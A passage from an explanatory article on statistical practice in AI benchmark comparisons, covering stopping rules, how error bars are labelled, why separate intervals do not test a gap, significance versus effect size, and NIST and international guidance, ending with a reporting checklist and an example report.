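Stopping when the estimate is precise enough is safer than stopping when the gap is significant. Ortin recommends repeating runs until an ordinary 95% confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width or the budget runs out. This rule doesn't directly bias the comparison toward A or B, because the width of the interval for the gap doesn't depend on which model is ahead. For a single right-or-wrong score, however, the interval is narrower near 0% and 100%, so a lucky streak can end the sampling early. With a target width of 10 points, the rule would stop after 35 successes in a row but would need about 380 attempts at a success rate of 50%. Using a confidence sequence or fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem. Fixing the number is simpler when the budget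 covers the whole evaluation.

### What an error bar can mean

A paper that reports A's score as "60.0 ±" some number could mean any of these:

| Meaning | ± points |
|---|---|
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy, from the five run scores | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation of the five run scores | 2.4 |
| Standard error for generalized accuracy | 2.8 |
| 95% confidence interval for benchmark accuracy | 3.0 |
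| 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy | 5.5 |

Readers can't tell from the number alone whether an error bar shows a standard error or a confidence interval. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked informally, not systematically, at how AI companies and evaluators label their error bars. Google DeepMind reported accuracy with standard errors for a multi-agent mathematics system, Scale AI's leaderboard called its figures only a "range", and Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in just two views of the data. METR, an evaluator, was the only one Arawjo found that drew 95% intervals and clearly said so.

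Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that this could describe either a standard error or a confidence interval. If "within problems" means resampling only the answers and keeping the problems fixed, the bars apply only to benchmark accuracy, and model A's standard error would be 1.0 point instead of 2.8.

Error bars of one standard error cover the true value about 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues that readers treat them as nearly certain to contain it. For A's lead, such a bar would run from 1.5 to 5.5 points. A reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would conclude that A is better, but the actual 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 7.4 and so includes zero.

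### Separate intervals don't test a gap

Even correct 95% intervals for A's and B's scores would not show whether A is better. The intervals run from 54.5% to 65.5% for A and from 50.9% to 62.1% for B, and they would overlap until the gap between the scores reached 11.2 points. The paired test requires a gap of only 3.9 points. With a lead of 8 points, most readers would see the overlap and dismiss the lead as noise, although it would be four standard errors.

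Arawjo begins with a chart in which GPT-5.5's error bar of one standard error doesn't overlap any other, then doubles the bars and points to the resulting overlap. The doubled bars describe each score better, but the overlap does not show that GPT-5.5's lead was luck. Arawjo concedes in a footnote that intervals can overlap slightly when a difference is significant, and notes in the text that two 95% intervals that just touch imply a p-value of about 0.006. That figure is for independent scores, and pairing them by question would make the p-value smaller.

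The solution is to plot the difference between the models, with its own interval, for every comparison the paper discusses. On a leaderboard, this could be each model's difference from the top model or from a fixed reference model. Arawjo also suggests bars that fade between the 95% and 99.9% limits, citing experiments in which readers judged such plots more accurately than bars with hard ends.

### Not significant, not equal, not important

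Treating "not significant" as "equal" can lead to contradictions when there are more than two models. In the MMLU-Pro mixed model, after Holm's correction, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 did not differ significantly from either Mistral-7B-v0.1 or Yi-6B, but those two differed significantly from each other. Leaderboards that give "tied" models the same rank will regularly have this problem.

A related mistake is to conclude that one new model is better than another because only the first is significantly better than the baseline. Suppose the first beats the baseline by 4.1 points and the second beats it by 3.5, both with a standard error of 2.0. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.08, so only the first improvement is significant. But the two new models differ by just 0.6 points, and these results provide almost no evidence that the first is better than the second. Supporting that claim requires a test that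 compares the two new models directly.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how much a difference matters. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) tested a new formula for measuring how similar two texts are from their embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them). Across 11 embedding models and seven data sets, the average correlation with human judgements, multiplied by 100, rose from 65.83 to 66.12. This 0.29-point gain had a one-sided p-value of 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁰.

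Ai also reports an effect size, Cohen's d, which divides a gap by a standard deviation, and calls its value of 0.027 negligible. But that standard deviation mostly reflects differences between embedding models, which cancel in a paired comparison. Dividing the same 0.29-point gain by the standard deviation of the paired differences, 0.356, gives 0.82, which would usually count as large. Unlike either value of d, the gain in points helps readers decide whether to switch formulas, because they can weigh it against the effort of switching.

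The p-value is also far too small for a claim about embedding models in general. This is pseudo-replication again, because each embedding model contributes seven of the 77 results. Averaging each model's seven results first leaves 11 gains and a one-sided p-value of about 0.005. The new formula probably helps slightly, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value with ten decimal places makes it seem.

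### How often papers report uncertainty

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models and appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. This is the source of the common claim that 84% of benchmark papers include no statistical test.

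A standard error or a confidence interval was therefore enough to count, so the share of papers with an actual test may be lower than 16%. The experts' judgements were also not very consistent. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The figure describes how benchmark creators presented their first results, not how companies compare models at release. Bean and colleagues point out that their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The sample also ends in 2024, before Miller's paper could have had much influence. The figure is therefore good evidence that testing was rare in academic benchmark papers, but it can't show whether the practice has improved since.

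The same review found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, so most don't meet the assumption behind intervals for generalized accuracy.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that is the most detailed official text on the subject. The draft, which was open for comment until the end of March, covers voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks, and for analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

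Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study agent reliability, discusses the statistical part in more detail. The draft names the random sampling of answers and the hypothetical sampling of questions as two sources of variation. It adds that prompt format and the conditions in which an agent works may cause further variation that the analysis misses, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question.

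The draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task themselves, want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to report how much results on each task vary between runs, because one agent may fail on the same tasks every time, which its developer can investigate, while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably. Readers who only want to compare scores could use the same data to estimate the sampling variance and question variance of a gap.

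NIST's separate publication on mixed models, from February 2026, asks evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed joint guidance in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run several trials per question, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It also advises them to keep full logs, including the model version, provider and all settings.

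The document describes preregistration as best practice in AI evaluation. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before they get access to the model. This would prevent most of the selection described above, since the pairs, the runs and the stopping point would be fixed before anyone saw a score. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to decide how to correct for multiple comparisons.

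### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim that one model beats another:

- Whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.
- The number of questions, and any groups they come in, such as passages or code repositories.
- The number of runs of each model, including any the analyst discarded and why.
- What changes at random from run to run. This may be only the answers, or also the server conditions, the prompt, the judge or the training seed.
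- The formula. For a mixed model, this means every random effect, including the model-by-question interaction, and the method for the degrees of freedom. For a simpler test, it means the unit of analysis, so that readers can rule out pseudo-replication.
- Whether the test has one tail or two, the significance level, and when the analyst chose them.
- The gap in points, with an interval and its confidence level.
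- How many comparisons the analyst made, how often they looked at the results before the end, and how they corrected for both.
- The score of every answer, labelled by model, question and run. With these 2,000 rows, a reader who disagrees with any choice above can redo the analysis.

If A and B's evaluators had planned their analysis in advance, their report could read:

> We tested whether models A and B differ in accuracy on questions like those in this benchmark (generalized accuracy). Each model answered all 200 questions five times. Every run drew new answers from the same trained model, with the same prompt and settings, and we discarded no runs. A scored 60.0% and B scored 56.5%. A's lead is 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 7.4 (standard error 2.0, two-tailed p = 0.08, based on the 200 paired differences). A mixed-effects model that adds run effects (`score ~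 model + (1|question) + (1|model:question) + (1|model:run)`, with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom) gives p = 0.10. We chose a two-tailed test at the 5% level and five runs per model before we began, and looked at the scores only after the last run. We compared no other models, so we made no correction for multiple comparisons. These results do not establish which model is better on such questions, or that the two are equal, because the design had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap smaller than 5.6 points. In a planned secondary analysis of these 200 questions alone, a t-test on the ten run scores gives a 95% interval from 0.04 to 6.96 points for A's lead (p = 0.048). We have published the score of every answer.

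A one-line result, as in a table or an announcement, should give the gap and its interval, for example "A scored 3.5 points higher than B (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.4)."
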